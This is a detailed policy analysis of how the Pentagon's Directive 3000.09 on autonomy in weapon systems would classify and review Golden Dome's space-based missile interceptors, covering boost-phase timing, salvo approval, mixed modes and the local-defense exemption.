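# US autonomous weapons policy applied to space-based missile interceptors

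## Space-based interceptors and the Pentagon's rules on autonomy

A space-based interceptor is a weapon kept in orbit that accelerates toward a missile in flight and destroys it by colliding with it. No country has such weapons in service. The United States is paying twelve companies to prototype them for Golden Dome, a homeland missile defense program that President Donald Trump began by executive order in January 2025. Many of these interceptors would have to hit a missile within a few minutes of its launch, so a computer may have to make part or all of the decision to fire. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems," has been the Pentagon's written policy on such weapons since 2012. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, and it names the senior officials who must approve some of them.

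The idea of shooting down missiles from orbit is much older than Golden Dome. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars", included a plan for orbiting interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles. Trevithick (2026) writes in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* that the initiative suffered from technical problems and high costs and never came close to its goals.

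### How an orbiting interceptor works

A missile's boost phase is the first part of its flight, while its rocket motors burn, and lasts roughly three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile. According to Scoles in *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (August 2026), satellites sense the launch and send out an alert with information about the missile's path, and an interceptor receives the order to fire almost immediately. Between the alert and the order, computers have to predict where the still-accelerating missile will be and find an interceptor that can get there in time. The interceptor then fires its own motor, leaves its orbit and steers itself into the missile. It needs no explosive because they collide at several kilometers a second.

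Todd Harrison, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, told Scoles that space-based interceptors work similarly to the ground-based ones the United States already has, in that both find a missile, predict its path, and calculate where to meet it. Interceptors in orbit are attractive because they could hit a missile early, while its motors are still burning. At that point, the missile is still far from the United States and has not yet released its warhead or the decoys that would later hide the warhead from a defender.

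Early hits are expensive, though, because an interceptor cannot wait above a launch site. In low orbit, a few hundred kilometers up, it moves at more than seven kilometers a second and circles the Earth in about an hour and a half while the planet turns underneath. At the moment of any given launch, nearly all the interceptors are somewhere useless. Harrison estimates that about 1,900 would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth, the second being there in case the first misses. That is some 950 in orbit for each one in range. His figure also gives a feel for how short the reach is. If 1,900 interceptors cover the Earth's 510 million square kilometers twice over, each one covers about 540,000, which is a circle with a radius of a little over 400 kilometers. (This is a rough average, since real orbits bunch up at some latitudes.)

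The radius of that circle is at most about the interceptor's speed multiplied by the seconds left before the missile's motors burn out, and the area covered grows with the square of the radius. Losing a tenth of the flying time shrinks the area by almost a fifth, so keeping the same coverage would take about 2,350 interceptors instead of 1,900. The seconds a person spends deciding whether to shoot reduce the flying time. Requiring human approval of each shot therefore increases the number of interceptors needed, which gives program managers a reason to automate the decision regardless of how well the computer decides.

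Harrison's number is for a single incoming missile. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation and programs for Congress, considered ten intercontinental missiles launched nearly at once, either by a minor adversary or in a small attack by a larger one. Scoles reports that the CBO's estimate for this case was around 7,800 interceptor satellites. Only the few interceptors passing overhead can reach missiles launched together from one region, so a larger salvo requires a larger constellation. Even 7,800 satellites would not stop a large Russian or Chinese strike.

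Space Systems Command, the buying arm of the US Space Force, wants a constellation that can attack missiles in the boost phase; in midcourse, when a warhead coasts through space after the motors stop; and in the glide phase, when a hypersonic weapon glides through the upper atmosphere on its way down. A warhead on an intercontinental path coasts for about twenty minutes, so a person might well have time to approve a midcourse shot but not a boost-phase shot from the same interceptor. Any rule about human control would therefore be hardest to apply in the boost phase.

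### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

Space Force General Michael Guetlein directs the program. The Pentagon aims to have a first usable capability by summer 2028 and a finished system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

The interceptors are at the prototype stage. In late 2025 and early 2026, Space Systems Command signed twenty agreements with twelve companies, together worth up to $3.2 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Reveals $3.2B in Space-Based Interceptor Awards for Golden Dome* reports that the Space Force made the details public on 24 April 2026. Via Satellite's *Space Force Awards $3.2 Billion to 12 Companies for Space-Based Interceptor Work* (2026) lists the winners, which include established arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, along with SpaceX, Anduril and smaller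 firms such as True Anomaly and GITAI USA. The contracts are "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most of the ordinary procurement rules and which the military often uses for prototypes. Space Systems Command expects a demonstration, integrated with the rest of Golden Dome, by 2028.

The command's announcement also says that tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to keep up with the speed and maneuverability of new missiles. That could mean anything from sorting sensor data to choosing targets. Harrison complained to Scoles in August that "there is no architecture", or at least none that the government had released. In November officials told DefenseScoop that they had a defined architecture. That design would determine where, if anywhere, a person approves a shot, but outsiders have seen little of it.

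All known American tests have taken place on the ground. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed ground tests in the summer of 2026 (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). The program's first large-scale tests covered software and command and control, the network that links sensors, commanders and weapons. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson describes them as checks on new "sensor-to-shooter linkages". If the system includes a human decision, it would be made within those links. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said in November that the command system had passed its tests "with flying colors", but the program has published few specifics. Companies have announced plans to test prototype interceptors in orbit, but Trevithick writes that no such test is known to have taken place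 as of 4 December 2026.

China may have been the first to test a space-based missile interceptor. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in early December that a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, had fired a weapon in October at a missile launched from Earth. Nobody has said publicly whether it hit. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the tracking company LeoLabs found slight signs of odd behavior by the satellite on 2 September and 27 October, but not enough to confirm a weapons test. The Pentagon acknowledged knowing of the incident but gave no details.

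The 2028 date also depends on money that Congress has not yet agreed to provide. A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion, and Holmes says the program has committed all of it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million through annual appropriations and $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a special budget procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority. Senate appropriators disliked this approach, and their bill moves $9.4 billion of the request into annual appropriations, according to the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. DefenseScoop reports that the committee also wants an independent cost estimate. An independent estimate would be useful because Guetlein puts the cost of the architecture at $185 billion, while the CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years. *Senators question Golden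 Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that several senior senators questioned the system's cost and effectiveness in October.

By late November Congress had passed none of the year's appropriations bills, and a stopgap law that expires on 11 December was keeping the government open. Holmes told a conference in the middle of the month that the program was "not concerned" about the stopgap. A week later the White House asked Congress to include $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next stopgap. Otherwise the program would be "unable to continue production", according to the request, which is quoted in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Holmes's statement, and Guetlein had warned in August that the funding dispute put the program at risk. If the schedule holds, the department has about a year and a half to decide how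 much the first interceptors will do on their own.

### What the directive is

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is an internal policy that Congress did not enact and the department's leadership can rewrite. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the directive, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the original of 21 November 2012. Its opening paragraphs apply it to every organization in the department, including the armed services, the Joint Staff, the regional and functional combatant commands, and the defense agencies. They do not list companies, so a firm that builds interceptors meets the directive through its contract terms and the department's requirements for accepting the weapon.

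For the organizations it binds, the directive covers a weapon from design and testing through use in combat. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It does not exclude weapons in orbit, so being in space does not by itself exempt a self-guided interceptor from the directive as a whole.

Since September 2025, the department has also called itself the Department of War, under an executive order that allows the name as a secondary title. Its legal name is still the Department of Defense, and the 2023 text uses that name.

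In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, gives several reasons for the new edition. The department must review its directives every ten years and then cancel, extend or revise them. By 2022 it had also adopted ethical principles for artificial intelligence and set up a chief digital and artificial intelligence office, neither of which existed in 2012, when the first version came out. The war in Ukraine had shown the value of weapons that keep working when jamming cuts the link to their operators. People also kept misreading the first version. Campaigners suspected the Pentagon of stockpiling autonomous weapons, while many inside it thought the policy banned them.

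The under secretary of defense for policy oversees the directive. Some autonomous weapons need special approval through a senior review, which has one round before formal development begins and another before the military fields the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both rounds. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The director of operational test and evaluation judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions, and the department's general counsel coordinates the legal review. The military departments and defense agencies that develop the weapons must design them to leave room for human judgment. For a Space Force weapon, that duty falls to the secretary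 of the Air Force, whose department includes the Space Force.

The Pentagon's rules exempt some weapons from senior review, including certain operator-supervised defenses against missile attack. Whether an orbiting interceptor qualifies for this exemption is one of the harder questions in interpreting the rules.

### The "human in the loop" that the directive does not require

Officials, think tanks and politicians often describe American policy as requiring a "human in the loop", which normally means that a person must approve each attack. A weapon with a person "on the loop" attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it, and one with a person "out of the loop" attacks with nobody able to intervene. Horowitz calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth and writes that the directive's drafters left the phrase out on purpose.

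Horowitz is not neutral, since he is defending his own office's work and wants the military to adopt autonomy faster, but the text supports him on this point. It requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate or how long before a shot they may exercise that judgment.

Horowitz's examples show how broadly the wording can be read. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980, normally fires under a person's direct control. When more threats come in than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode and it engages them by itself. Horowitz finds human judgment in the commander's decision to authorize the system and the operator's decision to turn on the automatic mode. He then imagines an air-to-air missile that uses image-recognition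 software to look for its target after launch, in a place where jamming has cut communications and nobody can call it back. He considers the decision to launch it sufficient human judgment, as it already is with today's radar-guided missiles.

By the same reasoning, a commander could switch a Golden Dome constellation to automatic during a crisis and count that as the human decision, without anyone approving individual shots. But the comparison is loose. A Phalanx operator is aboard the ship under attack and turns on the automatic mode against threats already on their way, while a commander who enables a worldwide constellation might be deciding hours or days ahead about missiles not yet launched, from unspecified locations. The directive's wording neither clearly rules out such a distant decision nor clearly makes it "appropriate".

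Horowitz also explains that, contrary to some beliefs, the directive bans no autonomous weapons and does not restrict research, experiments or prototypes. A weapon that the military could not use lawfully would still fail legal review, whether or not it was autonomous. The first round of senior review comes only when a weapon is about to leave the research and prototype stage, so on his account the twelve companies can build and test prototype interceptors without that review.

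American policy promises a human in the loop in one area, nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, commits the United States to keeping a person in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. This promise does not cover firing an interceptor that kills by collision, because the interceptor is not a nuclear weapon and firing it does not carry out a nuclear strike. That leaves the directive to govern the shot. Since the directive bans no weapon and does not require a person to approve each shot, the remaining question is whether it requires anything of a weapon that may have to fire before a person can decide.

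## How the directive classifies weapons, and where an orbiting interceptor falls

The directive's requirements for an orbiting interceptor depend on which category the interceptor fits. Under the Department of Defense's glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need review by senior officials, but autonomous weapons do unless an exemption applies. The directive's rules on testing, training and human judgment apply to both.

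Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that a person can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". They still count as autonomous because the operator can stop the weapon but does not choose its target.

### Who selects the target

A weapon that guides itself can still be semi-autonomous. Under the directive's glossary, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot, and steer the weapon in its final approach. An interceptor could do all of this and remain semi-autonomous, provided a person decided which missiles to attack. If the category excluded self-guidance, it would be useless for missile defense, because no person could steer an interceptor into a missile at several kilometers a second.

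Conversely, fairly old technology can count as autonomous. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

The glossary defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". This is more sensibly read as still meaning a decision to attack a particular target or group. The Department of Defense's 2012 version expressed that meaning more plainly, calling selection the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". The new wording could also cover software that picks a missile out of the sensor data and recommends it before the operator has done anything. But that reading conflicts with the definition of a semi-autonomous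 weapon, which lets software identify potential targets as long as the operator controls the decision to select them. It would also classify many weapons as autonomous even though a person approves every shot.

The two main definitions also overlap, because "autonomous" depends on what a weapon can do and "semi-autonomous" on what it is intended to do. A weapon that could choose its own targets fits both if the military intends to use it only against targets an operator has chosen. The rules on senior review resolve this in favor of intent, exempting semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

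Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, one of the twelve interceptor companies. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. The same hardware could be semi-autonomous under one set of procedures and autonomous under another, so an outsider could not determine an interceptor's category from its motor and seeker alone.

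### Four ways to fire the same interceptor

Suppose ten missiles launch from one field, one every ten seconds, and each burns for three minutes. Only the operator's role changes between rows of the table below, while the satellites, computers and interceptors stay the same.

| Arrangement | What the operator does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot-by-shot approval | Designates each missile | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
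| Salvo approval | Approves one attack on the salvo seen rising from the field | Semi-autonomous if the salvo is a "specific target group", otherwise autonomous | Depends on the category |
| Automatic mode with a veto | Switches on a mode that attacks anything matching set criteria, and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required unless an exemption applies |
| Automatic mode without a veto | Switches on the same mode and cannot stop it | Autonomous | Required |

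A system that needs an operator's approval for each shot is easy to classify, but the label guarantees less human control than it seems to. A computer could recommend ten missiles as targets, match each with an interceptor and wait for ten key presses. The definition sets no minimum for the time or information the operator must have. An operator who confirmed every recommendation within a second would still have selected the targets, at least formally. Any safeguard against this would have to come from the directive's separate requirements for usable controls, trained operators and appropriate human judgment.

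The automatic mode with a veto resembles the Navy's Phalanx gun after its operator has switched it to automatic. If the operator could not use the veto before the damage was done, the system would be classified as automatic without a veto, even if its controls included one.

If no operator can veto its attack, the interceptor resembles Horowitz's hypothetical air-to-air missile, which nobody can recall after launch. This version also most clearly needs senior review. The exemptions for autonomous weapons that use lethal or kinetic force all require an operator who can intervene. The only exemption without that requirement covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and an interceptor that hits a missile uses kinetic force. Without a waiver, the Space Force would need approval in both rounds of review.

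### When a salvo counts as a "specific target group"

Salvo approval is the hardest of the four to classify. Its classification also matters most, because a fast defense that uses it could count as semi-autonomous. The glossary describes a specific target group as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Neither a general class of targets nor a type, such as one model of tank, qualifies.

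The 2012 directive used the term without defining it. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, writes that the term had caused considerable confusion. He considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text, since it helps settle how much autonomy a weapon can have before it counts as autonomous.

Ten missiles on an operator's screen fit the definition well. They come from one place at about the same time, the sensors track each one separately, and anyone could list the group's members. Approving an attack on those ten tracks looks much like approving an attack on a particular flight of aircraft.

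Missiles that appear after the operator's approval are the difficult case. An operator who approves the interception one minute after the first launch has seen seven of the ten missiles leave the ground. If the approval covers only those seven tracks, the remaining three need another approval. If it covers "the salvo", the operator has approved a description, and software has to decide whether each later missile fits it.

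Waiting for all ten missiles would avoid the ambiguity, but the first would then have 90 seconds of burning left instead of 120. Because an interceptor's coverage grows with the square of its flying time, the area from which it could reach that missile would shrink by about 44 percent. The operator could instead approve the first seven immediately and the other three later, which preserves the flying time but requires a second decision in the middle of an attack. A program manager might well prefer an approval that automatically includes later launches from the same field, but a system that worked this way would have a much weaker claim to be semi-autonomous.

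Just Security raises a similar problem with tanks. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. According to the article, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, because doing so arguably breaks the link to the human decision.

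Missiles are easier in one respect, since satellites can follow each one continuously from launch, so nobody has to guess which belonged to the original group. They become harder after the boost phase, when one approved missile separates into a warhead, a spent rocket stage and perhaps some decoys. Picking out the warhead probably still counts as homing in on a selected target, but the glossary does not cover a target that splits into several objects.

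It also does not limit the size of a group. Flights, formations and flotillas move together, which suggests a fairly compact group. But if 300 missiles rose from twenty fields and an operator approved attacks on all of them with one key press, a Pentagon lawyer could describe them as twenty selected groups, or even as 300 individually selected targets. A critic could reply that nobody can exercise judgment over 300 tracks in a few seconds. That is a good objection under the requirement for appropriate human judgment, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not include that requirement.

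This affects a common argument about speed. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, describe a large attack in which several interceptors could reach each of hundreds of missiles. Software would have to assign interceptors to missiles, decide which missiles to leave for later layers of the defense, and determine which apparent launches are decoys or debris. They conclude that there would be "no time for a human decision on each shot".

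They are probably right that a person would not have time to approve each shot, but a semi-autonomous weapon only needs an operator to select the targets, and the operator may do that in groups. The glossary leaves ranking and timing to software, and matching interceptors to approved missiles and choosing which to attack first are close to those tasks. Separating missiles from debris is different, because if no person confirms the result, the computer has chosen what to attack. A defense could therefore be much too fast for shot-by-shot approval and still qualify as semi-autonomous, provided a person had time to approve the salvo.

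### Orders given before a launch

A commander might try to save even those seconds by giving an order beforehand, such as "engage any launch from this country tonight". The order limits the place and the time, but no missile is in the air when the commander gives it. It specifies a class of events, and software later identifies a particular object as belonging to that class. Under the glossary, this makes the system autonomous, because a general class of targets is not a specific target group.

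The best argument on the other side relies on the phrase "potential targets". If each of thirty identified silos holds one missile, an order to attack whatever rises from them refers to thirty missiles that exist before anyone launches them. One could argue that the commander has already selected those missiles as a discrete group, with the attack conditional on a launch.

That argument is reasonable for the silos but weak for a whole country. Mobile launchers can move or go uncounted, and a rocket carrying a weather satellite would also be a "launch from this country". Unlike an operator who sees the rocket rise, a commander who gave the order six hours earlier cannot consider whether it is an attack, so the software's criteria would have to distinguish attacks from satellite launches.

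The glossary allows "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch to count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make it likely that the seeker will detect only what an operator selected. The operator chooses a target first and then sets the search area around it. The broader order does not qualify on this basis, because the operator starts with a search area covering a whole country and accepts any target that appears in it.

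None of this makes the advance order unlawful or contrary to the directive. By Horowitz's reasoning, the order could provide the human judgment the directive requires while the weapon remains classified as autonomous.

### The mixed-mode rule

Golden Dome's leaders appear to be planning for more than one of these arrangements. General Guetlein told an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026 that the system's command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move toward "more and more automation" as a threat accelerates. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior military leaders see a key role for artificial intelligence in the command and control network.

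Paragraph 1.2.c of the directive deals with systems of this kind. It places weapon systems "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" among the autonomous systems that need senior approval, unless an exemption applies. The 2012 directive had no such clause. Scharre reads it as a clarification that a weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review, and he names the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot as examples of defenses with several modes. (The exemptions still apply to mixed systems. Horowitz notes that Phalanx does not need the review, because it is purely defensive.)

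The most autonomous intended mode therefore determines the category. A constellation intended to choose its own targets in wartime, even briefly, would count as autonomous even in peacetime, when it waited for a person's approval. Guetlein's assurance about peacetime describes how the military would normally run the system, so it does not affect the classification.

His remark can be read another way. "Automation" could mean faster tracking, better matching of interceptors to missiles, or quicker recommendations to an operator, all of which fit within a semi-autonomous system. But he contrasted automation with having a person in the loop, which would be strange if a person selected the targets at every level of threat. Gopalaswamy and Dant take him to be describing a "slider". They ask who would move it, which engagements the system would then take on by itself, and what would happen if an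 adversary learned what triggers the change. Those questions are mostly about authority to fire. The system would be classified as autonomous if the slider has any planned setting at which software selects the targets.

The Space Force could try to field interceptors that require human approval and add an automatic mode later through a software update. Under the directive, an autonomous system made by modifying a non-autonomous one still needs senior approval unless it is exempt. Combatant commanders also need that approval before they use or modify a weapon in ways that take it outside the exempt categories.

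The directive's reliance on intent is again the weak point. Software that could select targets does not count as an autonomous mode if nobody has yet planned to use it that way. Officials could in good faith describe the first version as semi-autonomous and postpone the harder classification. Guetlein's public description makes that more difficult, because it suggests that greater automation in a crisis is part of the plan from the start.

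### What counts as the weapon system

Guetlein was talking about command and control, and the computers that choose targets for Golden Dome may be on the ground or on other satellites, under a different contract, rather than aboard the interceptors. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the government "has not yet bought the decision", meaning that none of the awards so far includes the rule that connects a sensor to a shooter.

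Two exclusions in the directive might leave that part of the system uncovered. One exempts unarmed platforms, which would include a satellite that only tracks missiles. The other, which the department added in 2023, exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A contractor could argue that battle-management software, which processes tracks and assigns weapons to them, is an information system because it carries no warhead or motor and may serve many different weapons.

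If that argument succeeded, the interceptor would be hard to classify. Suppose the software picks a missile and orders an interceptor to hit it. Considered alone, the interceptor is not autonomous, because it did not select the missile. It is not semi-autonomous either, because no operator selected the missile, and the glossary defines an operator as a person. Scharre jokes that this definition removes any worry about "bots controlling bots". On the narrow reading of "weapon system", neither the software that chose the target nor the interceptor that destroyed it would fit a category in the directive.

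A broader reading avoids this result and has better support. The directive's glossary relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system." NIST's glossary page *Weapons System* quotes the dictionary's definition, which includes "all related equipment, materials, services, personnel" and whatever else the weapon needs to be self-sufficient. An interceptor is hardly self-sufficient without a track to follow and an order to fire. Scharre's examples also support the broader reading. He treats Aegis and Patriot, each a combination of radars, computers, launchers and missiles, as weapon systems with modes.

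The broader reading also makes it hard to decide where a weapon system ends. Golden Dome is supposed to connect interceptors in orbit with other layers of defense and a worldwide set of sensors. If everything connected to an interceptor belonged to its weapon system, all of Golden Dome might be one system, and a single automatic mode anywhere in it would make all of it autonomous. A workable boundary would include the software that selects an interceptor's targets and exclude sensors that merely supply data, but the directive does not set that boundary. It does set up a working group that can advise a military service on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when the service asks.

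### Proposals to redraw the definitions

The June 2026 order to update the directive also started an argument over these terms. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes the larger change. They accept that the current definition depends on the human role in targeting, but say people still apply it to the drone or munition that delivers the force. They would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including one "running as the software that commands" a munition.

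For an orbiting interceptor, a definition that includes software would cover the layer where the decision to fire is made, which a definition limited to munitions would miss. Battle-management software that could choose a missile and order the shot would itself be an autonomous weapon system, wherever it ran and whoever had built it. Bondar and Mande also point out that the memorandum treats AI as a stack of layers and requires people to be able to monitor and correct AI systems themselves, not only the munitions they direct.

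Their main evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where they say drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine's Delta software combines sensor reports, tracks drones and helps units coordinate. This shows that such software has become central to fighting, but it is weaker evidence about software that selects targets on its own. They say this software layer will "eventually" carry autonomous decisions across the whole process from detection to attack. Golden Dome may be a better example of their point than Ukraine.

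Bondar and Mande want the American military to adopt autonomy faster, but their proposed update to the directive could cover a great deal of software. They write that it would apply to any agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that filters intelligence reports or schedules ammunition deliveries can lead to a kill without selecting or engaging anything. Their formal definition is narrower, and the revised directive would have to follow it to avoid covering much of the Pentagon's software. A practical objection is that one battle-management program might command dozens of kinds of weapon, and the department would have to decide whether each software update required a new review of all of them.

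The department might be able to close the gap with a smaller change than creating a new category of "agents". If "weapon system" already includes the equipment a weapon needs to function, the department could state that this equipment includes software that selects the weapon's targets.

The Just Security article favors revision on roughly this scale. It opposes an overhaul and accepts the basic distinction between a person selecting the target and a machine selecting it. It asks the Pentagon to explain how narrowly a specific target group must be defined and how it classifies newer uses of AI, such as agents that draft attack plans for commanders. It shares some of CSIS's concern about software, warning that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms instead of in any one weapon.

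The main arguments for leaving the definitions alone are continuity and flexibility. Human Rights Watch (2023), which criticizes the directive and wants an international treaty on autonomous weapons, found that the 2023 edition kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system. Program offices have had years to learn that definition, and changing it could reopen questions about how weapons already in service are classified. More precise limits could also suit some weapons badly. A rule that an operator must have seen a group of targets within the past minute might make sense for missiles but not for a slow-moving flotilla.

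For boost-phase defense, though, the vagueness about groups makes the system's classification uncertain. If a group could include missiles that launch after the approval, a commander could approve a missile field in advance and the program could call the system semi-autonomous. If a group had to consist of objects already in view, the same system would be autonomous and would need either senior review or an exemption. The CSIS proposal would not resolve this because it does not specify what an operator has to do to select a group.

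## Why defenses against missiles were exempted from senior review

If software chooses an interceptor's targets, the interceptor needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The exemption most likely to help the Space Force is paragraph 1.2.d.(2), the local-defense exemption. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. It dates from 2012, when the weapons it covered were on warships, vehicles and military bases.

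### The automatic defenses of 2012

The 2012 exemption names no weapons, but Scharre, who led its drafting, later helped describe the kind that fit it. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defenses able to choose targets and fire under human supervision. Their American examples are Aegis, which protects Navy ships, and Patriot, the Army's mobile air and missile defense system. They also list guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, and devices on armored vehicles that destroy incoming rockets.

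In automatic mode, all these weapons fire at whatever meets criteria that people programmed in advance, unless an operator stops them.

The U.S. Navy says its last-resort defensive gun, Phalanx, can search for a threat, evaluate it, track it, fire and then assess whether the shots worked, all on its own. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the gun's purpose is to respond faster than a person could. The Navy later adapted it to protect land bases from rockets, shells and mortar rounds.

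Patriot crews can choose between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, recalls that when the Army introduced the system in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. Crews first used automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in each step.

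Scharre and Horowitz give several reasons why these weapons seemed acceptable. A person could not approve each shot quickly enough for the defense to be effective. The weapons attack objects, and they protect ships, vehicles and bases with people in them. Their operators are also on site and can physically shut the weapon down if its software fails or an enemy hacks it. Scharre and Horowitz admit that an operator may be too late to prevent the first wrong shot but can still prevent more. Armed forces had also used such defenses for decades by 2012, and a new review of all of them would probably have taught officials little.

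These are reasons to trust a supervised gun on a ship's deck, but only some of them apply to missile defense in general. The 2012 text was correspondingly narrow.

### What changed in 2023

When the Department of Defense rewrote the directive, it kept the core of the exemption but extended it to weapons farther from the people they protect.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
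| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" | Little or none |
| Targets | Any targets except humans | "Materiel targets" | Little or none |
| Purpose | "Local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same words | None |
| Fixed sites | "Manned installations" | "Installations with personnel", including networked defense from elsewhere | Wider |
| Ships, vehicles and aircraft | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" | Wider |
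| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt when "operationally deployed" | New exemption |

Some of the changes are only in wording. "Manned" became "with personnel" or "with onboard personnel", but the exemption for bases and crewed platforms still applies only if people are at the place under attack. "Human-supervised" became "operator-supervised", with essentially the same definition.

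Scharre says the new wording on targets also does not change the substance. "Materiel" is the military's word for equipment, so a supervised weapon may still attack missiles, vehicles and aircraft but may not select people as targets. Comparing the two versions supports him. Neither version stops a weapon from killing people inside its target, however, because an aircraft is materiel even when it has a crew.

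The addition of networked defense matters more. A radar, a launcher and an operator connected by data links can now protect a base from another location and remain exempt. Scharre says this removed a requirement that the weapon be in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand. The Department of Defense made that requirement explicit for ships and vehicles in 2012 with the word "onboard", but only implied it for bases, using the words "local" and "static" without specifying where the weapon had to be. Scharre's reading deserves weight because he led the drafting, but a lawyer in 2012 could have disputed that the requirement applied to bases.

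The change weakened one of the original reasons for leniency. An operator must still be able to intervene, but may now depend on a communications link to do it, with nobody nearby to cut the power if the link fails.

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Under the 2012 directive, putting such a weapon on a drone ship would have needed senior approval, but now it does not, even though there may be nobody aboard to protect. Scharre points out that this paragraph also omits the words about local defense and time-critical or saturation attacks. In this respect, the exemption for equipment without people is broader than the one for crewed ships.

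The new edition also dropped a sentence about lost communications. The 2012 text exempted semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms only if they were designed not to start choosing their own targets when the link to the operator failed. Its glossary counted spacecraft among those platforms, so the sentence would have covered an interceptor satellite. Its removal probably matters less than it seems, because a weapon intended to choose targets whenever its link fails has an autonomous mode. That triggers review unless another exemption applies, and an operator who has lost the link can hardly supervise the weapon.

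How far the wider wording reaches into orbit is a separate question, but the case for stretching it rests on a claim about risk.

### The claim that missile defense is low-risk

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, made that claim on a podcast in March 2026. If an orbiting interceptor went to senior review, he would be one of the three officials who had to approve it before formal development.

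Michael said the military was working out how much autonomy to allow based on the risk. He gave the hypothetical example of the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A person might not be able to identify the target by eye, but he saw little risk in an autonomous response "because it's in space" and would only be trying to hit an incoming weapon. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he also asked who could object to a laser that autonomously shot down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

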